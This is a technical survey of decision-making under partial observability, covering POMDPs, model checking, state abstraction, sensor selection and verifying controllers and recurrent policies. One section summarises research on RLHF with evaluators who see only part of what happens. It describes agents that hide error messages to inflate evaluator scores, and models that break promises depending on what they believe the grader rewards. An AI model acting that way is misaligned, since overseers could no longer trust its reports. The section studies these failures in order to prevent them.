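A model checker that accepts labels on true states can also measure disagreement between the world and the agent's input. If the state stores the latest sensor reading, as in the construction by Chatterjee and colleagues, a user can label every state where an obstacle is ahead but the reading shows none. Computing the probability of reaching such a state is then an ordinary reachability problem.

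### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

People who evaluate an agent have an observation function too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and training favours the behaviour they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens if the agent knows the full state but the evaluator does not.

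A run ξ has true value G(ξ). The evaluator sees only the observation O(ξ), forms a belief about which run produced it, and assigns the run its average value under that belief, G_obs(ξ). The true value of a policy π, J(π), is the average of G over its runs, and its apparent value, J_obs(π), is the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues show that standard RLHF, which ignores the evaluator's limited view, favours the policy with the highest J_obs, given unlimited comparisons and a deterministic observation function.

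The difference matters even in the river example. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1 and a fall 0. The evaluator sees the last inspection report and which bridge the agent takes, but not whether the agent falls. The evaluator knows that inspections are 90% reliable and assumes that the agent inspects once, so it gives 0.9 to every crossing that follows the report.

| Policy | Apparent value | True value |
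|---|---|---|
| Inspect once, then cross the bridge not reported as broken | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inspect until the report is "left", then cross right | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The second policy always ends up crossing the bridge on the right, so it falls whenever that bridge is broken. Like the careful policy, it never crosses a bridge reported as broken, and it gets the same score.

Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error into average overestimation E⁺ and average underestimation E⁻, which gives

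J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

For the policy that always crosses right, E⁺ is 0.45 and E⁻ is 0.05, and the difference is the missing 0.4. Training can go wrong when the policy with the highest apparent value is not truly optimal. Compared with a truly optimal policy, its apparent value is at least as high and its true value is lower, so the gap between the two values is larger. By the same equation, this requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the harmful forms "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification".

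Their example of inflation is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. An evaluator who sees a clean log may not suspect a hidden failure, and training then rewards the agent for hiding errors. Overjustification can arise when a successful installation normally produces no message. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

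J_obs equals J exactly when overestimation and underestimation cancel. Equality is guaranteed if all runs that look alike to the evaluator have the same value and the evaluator considers only runs that fit the observations, because each run then receives its true value. The evaluator does not need to see the whole state for this. At the river, it would be enough to see whether the agent fell.

Lang and colleagues prove that the averages also agree if the evaluator knows the policy and the environment and updates beliefs correctly, an assumption they call unrealistic. Such an evaluator could calculate the average without watching any runs, which is essentially what a model checker does. Individual scores can still be wrong. For example, the careful river policy gets 0.9 even for the runs in which it falls.

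Under a weaker condition, that the evaluator never values a run above its true worth, E⁺ is 0 and J_obs is a lower bound on J. Training on the evaluator's scores can still cause overjustification, because the agent raises its score by removing the evaluator's doubts, even when doing so lowers J.

### Recovering true values from partial feedback

If the learning system knows how the evaluator forms beliefs, it can sometimes work out the true values of runs, G, from the feedback. Let B be the matrix that turns the values of runs into the evaluator's average values for observations. If B·D = 0 for some change D in G, the feedback is the same for G and G + D. The feedback therefore determines G, up to a constant, only if B·D ≠ 0 for every nonzero D that could come from rewards on states. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

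The software example with hidden errors does not meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback gives only an average of the two values. In four small experiments, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that modelled the evaluator's view found it in three of them, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

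An evaluator is unlikely to have a probability for every possible run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a well-known experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the learning system knows about this mistake, it can treat the evaluators' praise as evidence that grasping is good. This is guaranteed to work if the features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator would believe in after some observation. It can fail if two features always appear together in the evaluator's beliefs, because the feedback then cannot separate their values.

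Evaluators' beliefs about the agent matter, as well as their beliefs about what it did. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that people's preferences depend on how capable they think the agent is. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that evaluators' beliefs are hard to model in open-ended tasks, because doing so requires a known correct answer or measurable beliefs.

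Agents can also adapt to what they expect an evaluator to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares how versions of a language model from early and late in reinforcement learning behave under different beliefs about the grader. The early version broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases under one belief and 24% under the other. The gap was much larger for the late version, which broke its promise in only 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

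## When does hiding part of the state cost nothing?

An evaluator who sees whether the agent fell can score every run at the river correctly without knowing which bridge was broken. Agents can also often do as well with part of the state as with all of it. Hiding features makes some states look the same to the agent, which is called aliasing. Aliasing is harmless if the policy would have taken the same action in all of those states, and harmful if it needs to take different ones.

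### A test for a finished policy

Suppose a model checker has verified a policy σ that reads the whole state, and its designer wants to use it in an agent that receives only obs(s). Let R be the set of states that σ can reach from the starting states. Some memoryless policy on observations behaves exactly like σ if and only if

obs(s) = obs(t) implies σ(s) = σ(t), for all s and t in R.

To see that the condition is sufficient, let π(z) be the action that σ takes in the states of R with observation z. The condition guarantees that this action is unique, so π(obs(s)) = σ(s) for every s in R. Since the two policies agree in every state of σ's chain, they induce the same Markov chain, and every probability verified for σ also holds for π.

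The condition is also necessary. If σ takes different actions in two states of R that share an observation, any memoryless policy on observations differs from σ in at least one of those states. If σ is randomized, the same argument applies to its action probabilities. Konsta and colleagues use this condition in a proof and note that comparing all pairs of states takes quadratic time.

In the river example, let σ be the policy that sees the whole state and crosses the sound bridge without inspecting. σ passes the test if obs hides only the last report, which σ never uses. It fails if obs hides which bridge is broken, because σ must take different actions in the two starting states.

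For a noisy sensor, the test requires σ to take the same action in any two reachable states that can produce the same reading, however rarely. With the sensor that is right 80% of the time, both states can produce both readings, so σ passes only if it takes the same action in both. The same policies would fail with a sensor that is right 99.9% of the time.

The test covers only reachable states, so whether the agent needs a sensor can depend on which states are reachable. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes a controller with two hazard sensors, each reading 0 or 1. The controller brakes at 00, steers at 01, and continues at 10 and 11. It needs both sensors if all four combinations can occur, but either one is enough if only 00 and 11 can. A model that omits rare combinations can therefore make a necessary sensor look redundant.

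A policy that fails the test may still have a safe replacement. On the three-by-three grid with sensors on the two squares above the goal, an agent that goes down first and then right fails because it cannot detect when it has reached the bottom row. Going right first and then down passes and is just as fast. At the river, inspecting once and following the report meets a failure limit of 0.1.

Memory can also separate aliased states. Konsta and colleagues report that an agent on the five-position line that sees only its distance from the goal needs about 4.74 steps on average with memory and 10 with the coin toss, while an agent that sees its position needs 4.

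### Merging states before there is a policy

Research on state abstraction concerns which states a designer can merge before choosing a policy. Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the proposed rules for merging states into five types in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises what each type preserves.

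The strictest rule is bisimulation, which merges states only if they behave alike. Two states s and t in the same class must have the same reward for each action, and must satisfy

Σ P(s, a, u) = Σ P(t, a, u)

for every action a and every class C, where both sums run over the states u in C. In other words, each action leads from s and from t into any given class with the same probability. For safety, we also require that failed states never share a class with other states.

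At the river, merging all states that differ only in the last report gives a bisimulation, because the report doesn't affect what happens when the agent crosses, and a new inspection replaces it. The merged model still has the Markov property, as *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) notes, so an agent that sees the current class gains nothing from remembering earlier ones. But the merged states must match exactly, and a tiny change in one transition probability can split a class.

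The other four rules compare values, meaning expected total rewards. They apply to safety if a run scores −1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. An action's value is then minus the probability of failing after taking it, given how the agent continues. The table shows which quantities one can compute correctly from the merged model.

| Merged states must agree on | Failure probability of every policy on the classes | Lowest possible failure probability | A best action |
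|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The values of all actions, under every policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The values of all actions, if the agent continues optimally | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| A best action and its value | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| A best action only | Not always | Not always | Yes, if found before merging |

The first column matters because trained policies are rarely optimal. Suppose two corridors lead to different rooms. The best action is equally safe in both rooms, but a mistake is fatal in only one. The corridors have the same action values if the agent acts optimally afterwards, so the third rule merges them. The merged model gives the correct risk for the best policy but can give the wrong risk for a policy that makes the mistake. Bisimulation keeps the corridors apart because they lead to different classes.

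Merging states only because they share a best action can lead even a perfect planner to choose a worse policy. Suppose a car can turn left onto an icy road or right onto a dry one. On both roads the best action is to drive slowly, and the car then crashes with probability 0.2 on the ice and 0.01 on the dry road. The best policy turns right. This policy passes the test above even if the car cannot distinguish the roads, so its crash probability stays at 0.01. But if the designer merges the roads before planning, both turns lead to the same state, and the planner has no basis for choosing the dry road.

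Walsh and colleagues illustrate the rules with a grid world whose states also contain a colour and a counter. The agent can increase either one, but receives a penalty for doing so. The penalty for increasing the counter is always the same, so the counter affects no action's value. The penalty for increasing the colour depends on the current colour, but the best policy never increases it. Merging states that have the same optimal value for every action therefore keeps the two coordinates and the colour. Merging states that share a best action and its value keeps only the coordinates. Merging all states that share a best action keeps just the horizontal coordinate, and standard planning methods then find a worse policy.

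### Events that a supervisor cannot see

Control theory has an exact condition for controllers that remember what they have observed. In a discrete-event system, a plant produces a sequence of events. A supervisor can forbid some events, called controllable, but cannot make any event happen. Its sensors report only the observable events. A specification K is the set of sequences that the supervisor should allow, including every beginning of an allowed sequence. P(s) is the sequence s with the unobservable events removed.

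- K is controllable if, for every s in K and every uncontrollable event e that can follow s, the sequence se is also in K.
- K is observable if, for all s and t in K with P(s) = P(t) and every event e that can follow both, either se and te are both in K or neither is.

The second definition comes from Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). A supervisor can enforce exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable. If the plant also has tasks to complete, Su's *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* adds the condition that K and the plant agree on which allowed sequences count as complete. Observability resembles the test for finished policies, but it compares whole histories instead of single observations, and permissions instead of actions.

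Su's example is a warehouse in which two cars drive through tracks 1 to 4 in order and must never be on track 1, 2 or 3 together. The supervisor can stop a car from entering track 1, 3 or 4, but not from moving from track 1 to track 2. Sensors report when a car enters track 1 or track 4.

The specification that allows every collision-free sequence is neither controllable nor observable. It is not controllable because, when one car is on track 2 and the other is on track 1, nothing can stop the car on track 1 from driving into the other. It is not observable because, once one car has entered track 1, the other may follow only after the first has moved on, and the sensors do not report when that happens. A stricter specification lets a car enter only if the other has not started or has already reached track 4. This specification is controllable and observable, and a single traffic light at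 track 1 can enforce it.

Su then moves the sensor from track 4 to track 3. The sensors still report two events per car, but a suitable supervisor no longer exists. The second car could safely enter track 1 once the first had reached track 3. But it would later have to enter track 3 itself, and the sensors would not show whether the first car had left. The supervisor would have to hold it outside track 3 forever, because the model has no clock and so waiting gives no information.

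Checking observability takes fairly little computation. Lecture notes by Schmidt give a method whose running time grows as |Y|²|X|, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states in the models of the plant and the specification. Finding a good specification is harder, because two observable specifications can combine into one that is not observable. Suppose a robot must not start while a door is open, and no sensor reports the door. The supervisor can keep the door shut and let the robot start, or it can let the door open and prevent the robot from starting. It cannot let the door open and also let the robot start whenever the door is shut, so there is no single most permissive solution.

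The classical remedy is a stricter condition called normality, under which the supervisor may forbid only events it can observe. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) proposes a condition between observability and normality. It compares sequences that look the same to the supervisor within a fixed set larger than K, instead of only within K. The union of specifications that meet this condition also meets it, and in two transport examples the condition allowed more behaviour than normality did.

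### Choosing the sensors

Konsta and colleagues call their design question the optimal observability problem. The budget limits the number of different observations, not counting the one for the goal. The problem is undecidable for policies in general, but NP-complete for deterministic memoryless ones. A proposed observation function and policy can be checked in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method is known for finding them. For randomized memoryless policies, the problem can be decided with memory polynomial in the size of the model.

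The test for finished policies shows how few observations an agent needs to match full observability. If σ is an optimal policy and obs(s) = σ(s), the sensor reports which action to take, and the number of observations equals the number of different actions that σ uses. An agent on a square grid of any size needs only two observations, "right" and "down", if the goal is in the bottom right corner. Konsta and colleagues find the minimum by solving the MDP once for every subset of its actions, which is practical if there are few actions.

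Such a sensor may be impossible to build, since it has to compute the right action itself. Konsta and colleagues therefore also study a version in which the designer can only switch location sensors on or off. The agent learns its exact position where a sensor is on and nothing where it is off. On a 15-by-15 grid, the agent can do as well with 14 sensors as with 224, one for every position other than the goal.

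To choose an observation function and a policy together, they make both unknown. The variable y(s, o) is 1 if state s gives observation o and 0 otherwise, and x(o, a) is the probability of taking action a after observing o. The chain's transition probabilities become

Tr(s, s′) = Σ y(s, o) · x(o, a) · P(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all observations o and actions a. A general-purpose constraint solver, Z3, then looks for values that keep the expected cost within the limit. With 15 minutes per problem and deterministic policies, it could find optimal observation functions for a line of 377 positions and a 24-by-24 grid. Trying every observation function in turn worked only up to a line of nine.

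Loosening the limit on steps sometimes made the problem harder to solve. On a line of seven positions, the solver took 0.08 seconds with the optimal limit of 2 steps and 15 seconds with a limit of 4.5, and it ran out of time with limits from 4.75 to 5.5. Above 5.5 it was fast again. Konsta and colleagues suspect that a looser limit enlarges the search space but also increases the number of solutions.

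Zvizdenco and colleagues' faster method instead splits the POMDP into parts to find promising observation functions. *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Selection for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2024) poses the problem for noisy sensors with different prices.

Designers can also trade sensors against memory. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu (2017), in *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, ask whether adding at most ν observations lets a policy with at most μ memory nodes reach a goal with probability 1. In their smallest example, an agent starts in the leftmost of three cells and must grab a treasure in the rightmost. It loses if it grabs too early or hits a wall. If all cells look alike, it needs three memory nodes, one for each step of "right, right, grab". If the treasure's cell has its own observation, it needs only two.

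This problem is NP-complete when μ and ν are fixed. Whether a finite Markov chain reaches a goal with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Chatterjee and colleagues can therefore encode the problem in true-or-false variables and use a standard logic solver. They tested this approach on three well-known families of planning problems.

| Problem | Observations in earlier models | Observations that are enough | Memory nodes |
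|---|---|---|---|
| Escape: evade a pursuer | 179 | 5 | 5 |
| Hallway: reach a goal without hitting traps | 16 | 2 | 3–4 |
| RockSample: collect two good rock samples | 15 | 2–3 | 2–3 |

In the smallest Escape problem, 8 memory nodes reduce the number of observations to 4, and 12 reduce it to 3. The largest had 10,003 states and took about 25 minutes. These savings hold when the agent only has to reach the goal eventually, so an agent with fewer sensors may take much longer. The true-or-false encoding also cannot handle a requirement such as "succeed with probability at least 0.98", which depends on the exact probabilities.

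The owner of an existing system may want to remove an input without changing any decision. Simas proves that checking even one removal is coNP-complete if a compact circuit describes the system, so no polynomial-time method is known for the general case. Additional structure can make the check manageable. One of Simas's examples is a digit classifier built from decision trees, which takes 16 image blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce its predictions on 510 held-out images, but 15 are needed to reproduce them on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of images that shows why the classifier needs it. Whether the eleven-block version is good enough depends on whether such images can occur in use.

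## What can memory restore, and how is a policy with memory verified?

A policy with memory can use earlier observations to distinguish states that look the same now. This helps only if the earlier observations contain the missing information. The orchard game that Volk and colleagues modelled in Storm has one version in which they do and another in which they don't.

In the game, four trees start with four pieces of fruit each. On every turn the players roll a die. If it shows a fruit, they pick one of that kind if any are left. If it shows the raven, the raven moves a step closer. If it shows a basket, they choose which kind to pick, which is their only decision. Suppose the players can see which kinds they can still pick but not how much fruit is left. The model's 22,469 states then give only 546 different observations, or one for every 41 states on average. The best probability of winning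 is still 0.631, the same as when the players can see the full state. They can keep count because they know how much fruit each tree had at the start and observe every pick. The counts have at most 5⁴ = 625 combinations, so a finite memory is enough.

In the variant where somebody secretly removes fruit before play begins, the players can't work out how much is left by keeping count, because they don't know the starting amounts. They find out how much fruit a tree had only when it runs out. Hiding the counts therefore lowers their best probability of winning from 0.666 to 0.660.

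### Histories and beliefs

A history-based policy maps the whole sequence of observations and actions so far, z₀, a₀, z₁, a₁, …, zₜ, to an action. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with t, so a table with one entry per history soon becomes too large to store. A more convenient summary is the belief b, the probability distribution over states given the history, where b(s) is the probability that the world is now in state s.

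Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and observes z. Its new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s) / c,

where the sum runs over all states s. The sum predicts how likely the action was to lead to s′. The factor O(s′, a, z) then weights this prediction by how likely s′ is to produce the observation. Dividing by c, the total probability of observing z, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the observation function is deterministic, O is always 0 or 1, so the weighting simply removes every state that does not match the observation.

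The belief is all that a policy needs from its history, for two reasons. The probabilities of future states and observations depend on the current state and future actions, so once we know the belief, the rest of the history doesn't help predict them. The agent can also compute its next belief from its current belief, its action and the new observation. If two histories lead to the same belief, any plan therefore has the same chance of success after either. Kaelbling and colleagues use this to turn a POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so this MDP is fully observable.

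This argument assumes that the agent has the correct transition and observation probabilities and that the property concerns only future states. For a property such as "win within 30 rounds", the agent also needs the number of rounds left, which the designer can add to the state as a feature.

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number the agent can reach may grow exponentially with the number of steps. Storm therefore explores only some of them and computes a lower and an upper bound on the best probability. In both versions of the orchard game, the two bounds agree to five decimal places. Some questions can be answered using only the belief support, the set of states with positive probability, which is easier to track.

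### Inspecting the bridges more than once

At the river, the agent initially believes that the left bridge is broken with probability 0.5. If an inspection reports "left", the update gives

0.9 · 0.5 / (0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.5) = 0.9.

A second report of "left" raises the probability that the left bridge is broken to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 81/82, or about 98.8%. If the second report is "right", the probability returns to 0.5. Each "left" multiplies the odds by 9, and each "right" divides them by 9. The belief therefore depends only on the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports. Five "left" and three "right" give the same belief as two "left" and no "right".

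A natural policy is to inspect until one report leads by k, then cross the other bridge. It fails with probability 1/(1 + 9ᵏ).

| Lead required before crossing | Probability of failure | Average number of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 = 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 1/82 ≈ 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1/730 ≈ 0.14% | 3.7 |

Two inspections agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, which gives a lead of 2. If they disagree, the agent is back where it started. It therefore needs 1/0.82 pairs on average, or about 2.4 inspections, to reach that lead.

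If the agent must cross after two inspections, it has to guess whenever they disagree, so its probability of failure is 0.01 + 0.18/2 = 0.1, the same as after one. The improvement comes from continuing to inspect when the evidence is balanced. By requiring a larger lead before crossing, the agent can bring its risk arbitrarily close to 0, but never to exactly 0, as it would be if the agent could see which bridge is broken. A larger lead is always safer, so there is no best policy. These figures assume that inspections are 90% accurate and that their errors are independent.

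### How much a memoryless policy can lose

The best memoryless policy at the river fails 10% of the time because it can use only the latest report, which is wrong one time in ten. Choosing at random whether to inspect again does not make that report more reliable.

In other problems, the loss has no upper limit. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. The rewarded action differs between the two states. A reward after t steps is discounted by a factor of γᵗ. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the policies compare as follows.

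| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| See the state and choose the right action | 10 |
| Alternate between the two actions | 8 or more |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Always take the same action | −8 at best |

A policy that always takes the same action earns at most one reward before it reaches the state where that action is wrong, and it stays there forever. Tossing a coin is right half the time, so its gains and losses cancel. Alternating between the two actions is wrong at most once, on the first step, but the agent must remember its last action. All the differences in the table are proportional to R, so they can be arbitrarily large.

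Randomising helps in this example because the agent can recover from a wrong action. The coin eventually gets it out of a state where a fixed policy would be stuck, just as it brought the agent to the goal on the line of five positions. This does not work at the river, where the agent cannot recover from a wrong crossing.

Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) credits Littman with a 1994 proof that the problem is NP-hard, and with a maze in which the best memoryless policy does far worse than one with memory. The gap may be smaller in typical problems. In tests on a large public collection, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best history-based one in 60% of cases.

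Allowing random choices can make the best policy harder to find. For a blind agent, which always receives the same observation, finding the best deterministic memoryless policy only requires trying each action. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves that finding the best random mixture of actions is NP-hard even for this agent.

### Finite-state controllers and product chains

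A finite-state controller lies between a memoryless policy and one that stores its whole history. It has a finite set N of memory nodes. At each step, the current node and observation determine the action and the next node, possibly with some randomness. A memoryless policy is a controller with one node.

The river policy that waits for a lead of 2 needs three nodes, one for each possible lead before the latest report: "even", "left ahead" (by one) and "right ahead" (by one).

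| Memory node | No report yet | Latest report is "left" | Latest report is "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Inspect, stay at "even" | Inspect, go to "left ahead" | Inspect, go to "right ahead" |
| Left ahead | Cannot occur | Cross right | Inspect, go to "even" |
| Right ahead | Cannot occur | Inspect, go to "even" | Cross left |

To verify a controller, a model checker combines it with the environment. Each state of the resulting product chain is a pair (s, n), where s is the true state of the world and n is the controller's memory node. Write α(n, z, a) for the probability that the controller takes action a at node n after observing z, and η(n, z, n′) for the probability that it moves to node n′. With z = obs(s), the transition probabilities are

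Tr((s, n), (s′, n′)) = η(n, z, n′) · Σ α(n, z, a) · P(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all actions a. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula to check their controllers. The product is an ordinary Markov chain because the next pair depends only on the current one. The model checker can therefore solve the same kind of equations as for a memoryless policy.

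At the river, there are six states in which the agent has not yet crossed, and three memory nodes. Of the 18 pairs, 14 can occur. By symmetry, it is enough to consider the seven in which the left bridge is broken. In two of these the agent is about to cross, once safely and once onto the broken bridge. The other five need only three unknowns:

- x₀ is the probability of failure when the reports are balanced.
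- x₊ is the probability when the correct report, "left", is ahead by one.
- x₋ is the probability when the wrong report, "right", is ahead by one.

They satisfy

x₀ = 0.9 · x₊ + 0.1 · x₋
x₊ = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · x₀
x₋ = 0.9 · x₀ + 0.1 · 1.

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives x₀ = 0.18 · x₀ + 0.01, so x₀ = 0.01/0.82 = 1/82. This agrees with the belief calculation, although the model checker used only the true states and the controller's nodes.

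The product chain has at most |S| · |N| states, and solving its equations takes time polynomial in that number. Checking a given controller is therefore tractable, even though finding the best policy is undecidable in general. The search remains hard even if we fix the number of nodes in advance. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999) call this restricted search intractable in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, and reduce the work by restricting the model or the controller further.

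### Recurrent networks and false alarms

In reinforcement learning, policies with memory are usually recurrent neural networks. Such a network stores a list of numbers, which we will call its memory vector. (The usual name is "hidden state", but it belongs to the policy, not to the world.) In the simplest design, the network updates its memory vector by

hₜ = σ(W_x · xₜ + W_h · hₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the latest input, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the matrices W_x and W_h and the vector b come from training. The action depends on hₜ. The vector plays the same role as a memory node, but it can take infinitely many values, so the product chain may be infinite.

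Marzari and colleagues therefore state the verification problem in terms of memory vectors. Given an observation o, let H* be the set of memory vectors that some real history could have produced by that point. The policy violates the property if

f(h, o) ∈ Y for some h in H*,

where f(h, o) is the network's output and Y is the set of forbidden outputs.

The hard part is describing H*. Many verifiers compute a lower and an upper bound for each number in the vector and allow every combination of values within the bounds. This set contains all of H*, so if the verifier finds no violation in it, none exists. But the set usually also contains vectors that no history can produce.

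For example, suppose a network at the river stores two numbers, u for the lead of "left" over "right" and v for the lead of "right" over "left". In every real history, v = −u. If the verifier only constrains both numbers to lie between −1 and 1, it must also check u = v = 1, which would mean that each report is ahead of the other. This input never occurs in training, and the network might cross the wrong bridge when given it. The verifier would then report a violation that cannot happen. The problem gets worse over longer runs, because the verifier passes the impossible vectors through the next update along with the real ones.

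### Replacing the network with a controller

One solution is to replace the network with a finite-state controller and verify that instead. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, do this in a loop:

1. Train a recurrent network on sample runs.
2. Insert a small network that compresses the memory vector into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3ᴮ different memories, which become the controller's nodes.
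3. Run the modified network, and record which node follows which after each action and observation.
4. Build the product chain and check the property.
5. If the property fails, find the pairs of states and nodes responsible. If the controller's choices there are close to random, train the network on more runs from those states. Otherwise, increase B.

Once the controller exists, checking it takes little time. In a navigation task on a five-by-five grid with a moving obstacle, the whole procedure took 312 seconds, including 2.2 seconds for verification. The controller reached its goal without a collision with probability 0.95. An older tool that searches for the best policy directly ran out of memory on this problem. On a 30-by-30 grid, whose chain had about four million states, the probability was 0.97, but the procedure took 17 hours.

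A controller often needs only a few nodes. In the eleven-location maze, two nodes suffice for the best policy, which takes 4.3 moves on average, and the extracted controller took 4.33. The method did worse on a task in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth drilling. On a medium-sized problem, its average reward was 15.0, compared with 19.2 for a standard planner. The training runs came from a method that treats the state as if it will soon be fully visible. That method never checks a rock, so Carr and colleagues had to force the agent to check some.

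The guarantee covers only the extracted controller. Carr and colleagues point out that it does not apply to the network, which may act differently after some histories. A designer who wants to rely on the proof has to deploy the controller.

Hudák and colleagues train their networks by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator, so training doesn't rely on a method that assumes full observability. In the rounding method of extraction, each extra number can triple the node count. Their new method instead trains a second network to imitate the first, using a number of nodes chosen in advance. Training took about 23 minutes per problem, and extraction took at most 8 minutes. The next table shows the probability of reaching the goal on three large problems. The extracted controllers had three nodes each.

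| Problem | States | Controller from a leading planner | Recurrent network, in simulation | Extracted controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The network's figures are averages over 512 simulated runs, while a model checker computed the values in the last column from the product chain. Extraction reduced performance only slightly on these problems, but the planner was clearly better on a smaller rock-sampling problem. Extraction also reduced performance more when a single controller had to work in thousands of variants of a model. In one such problem, with 7,056 variants, the imitating network performed about as well as the original if it could store continuous numbers, but not if it was limited to a few nodes, so the loss came from limited memory rather than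 poor imitation.

### Estimating violations in the network itself

The alternative is to keep the network and accept a statistical answer. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the share of possible memory vectors that lead to a forbidden action. They prove that computing this share exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

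During training, their method records each state together with the network's memory vector in that state. A classifier then learns which vectors are feasible in which states. To check a state, the method draws random vectors, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how often the rest lead to a forbidden action. The test problem was a grid with obstacles, where the agent sees only the neighbouring squares and must not choose an action that leads to a collision.

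| Grid | Violations among all random vectors | Violations among vectors the classifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

On the smallest grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also determine exactly which vectors were feasible, and the share of violations was again 1.4%, so nearly all of the 23.9% were false alarms. On the 8 × 8 grid, the share was still 13.4% after filtering, although the policies had performed well in training. Sampling took less than a tenth of a second in each case. A method that calculates the share without sampling took about 17 minutes on the 8 × 8 grid and did not finish on the largest grid within 45 minutes.

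The error bound adds the classifier's measured error rate, a margin for the uncertainty in that rate, and a margin for sampling. To keep the sampling error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the method needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

accepted vectors. On the smallest grid, a million random vectors gave a total error of at most 1 percentage point with 99% confidence. Halving ε requires four times as many vectors, so the method is poorly suited to very rare failures.

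Unlike the probabilities from a product chain, these percentages measure a share of the accepted vectors and do not account for how often the agent would use each one. A policy with a violation share of 1% could fail in almost every run if the dangerous vectors are common, or almost never if they are rare. The result also depends on which histories occurred during training. If training missed some kind of history, the classifier may reject the memory vectors that such histories produce, and the check would then miss any violations those vectors cause.

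Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need another verification approach because they process a history of varying length directly instead of compressing it into a memory vector at each step. Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformers as an open problem, partly because the attention mechanism, which relates parts of the history to one another, does not fit the piecewise-linear methods used for simpler networks.

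## Can a safe policy be found or enforced when the state is hidden?

A model checker can verify a given finite-state controller in polynomial time, but the difficulty of finding one depends on what it must achieve. An algorithm can decide whether an agent can reach a goal with certainty, but no algorithm can always find the highest probability of reaching it. Methods for reaching a goal with certainty can also be used to build shields, which keep an agent safe while it learns.

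### How hard the questions are

In an MDP, linear programming can compute in polynomial time the highest probability of reaching a goal. Results collected in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) show that hiding the state makes almost every question harder, some more than others. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) adds the result for controllers of limited size.

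| Question about a POMDP | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can the agent collect a given total reward in a limited number of steps? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a controller of limited size achieve a given expected reward? | ETR-complete |
| Can the agent reach a goal with probability 1 and never enter a bad state? | EXPTIME-complete |
| How likely is the agent to stay safe forever, at best? | An algorithm can approximate the answer |
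| How likely is the agent to reach a goal, at best? | No algorithm can even approximate the answer in general |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and all known methods for them take exponential time in the worst case. EXPTIME-complete problems provably take exponential time. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real-number solution. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the PSPACE result in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987).

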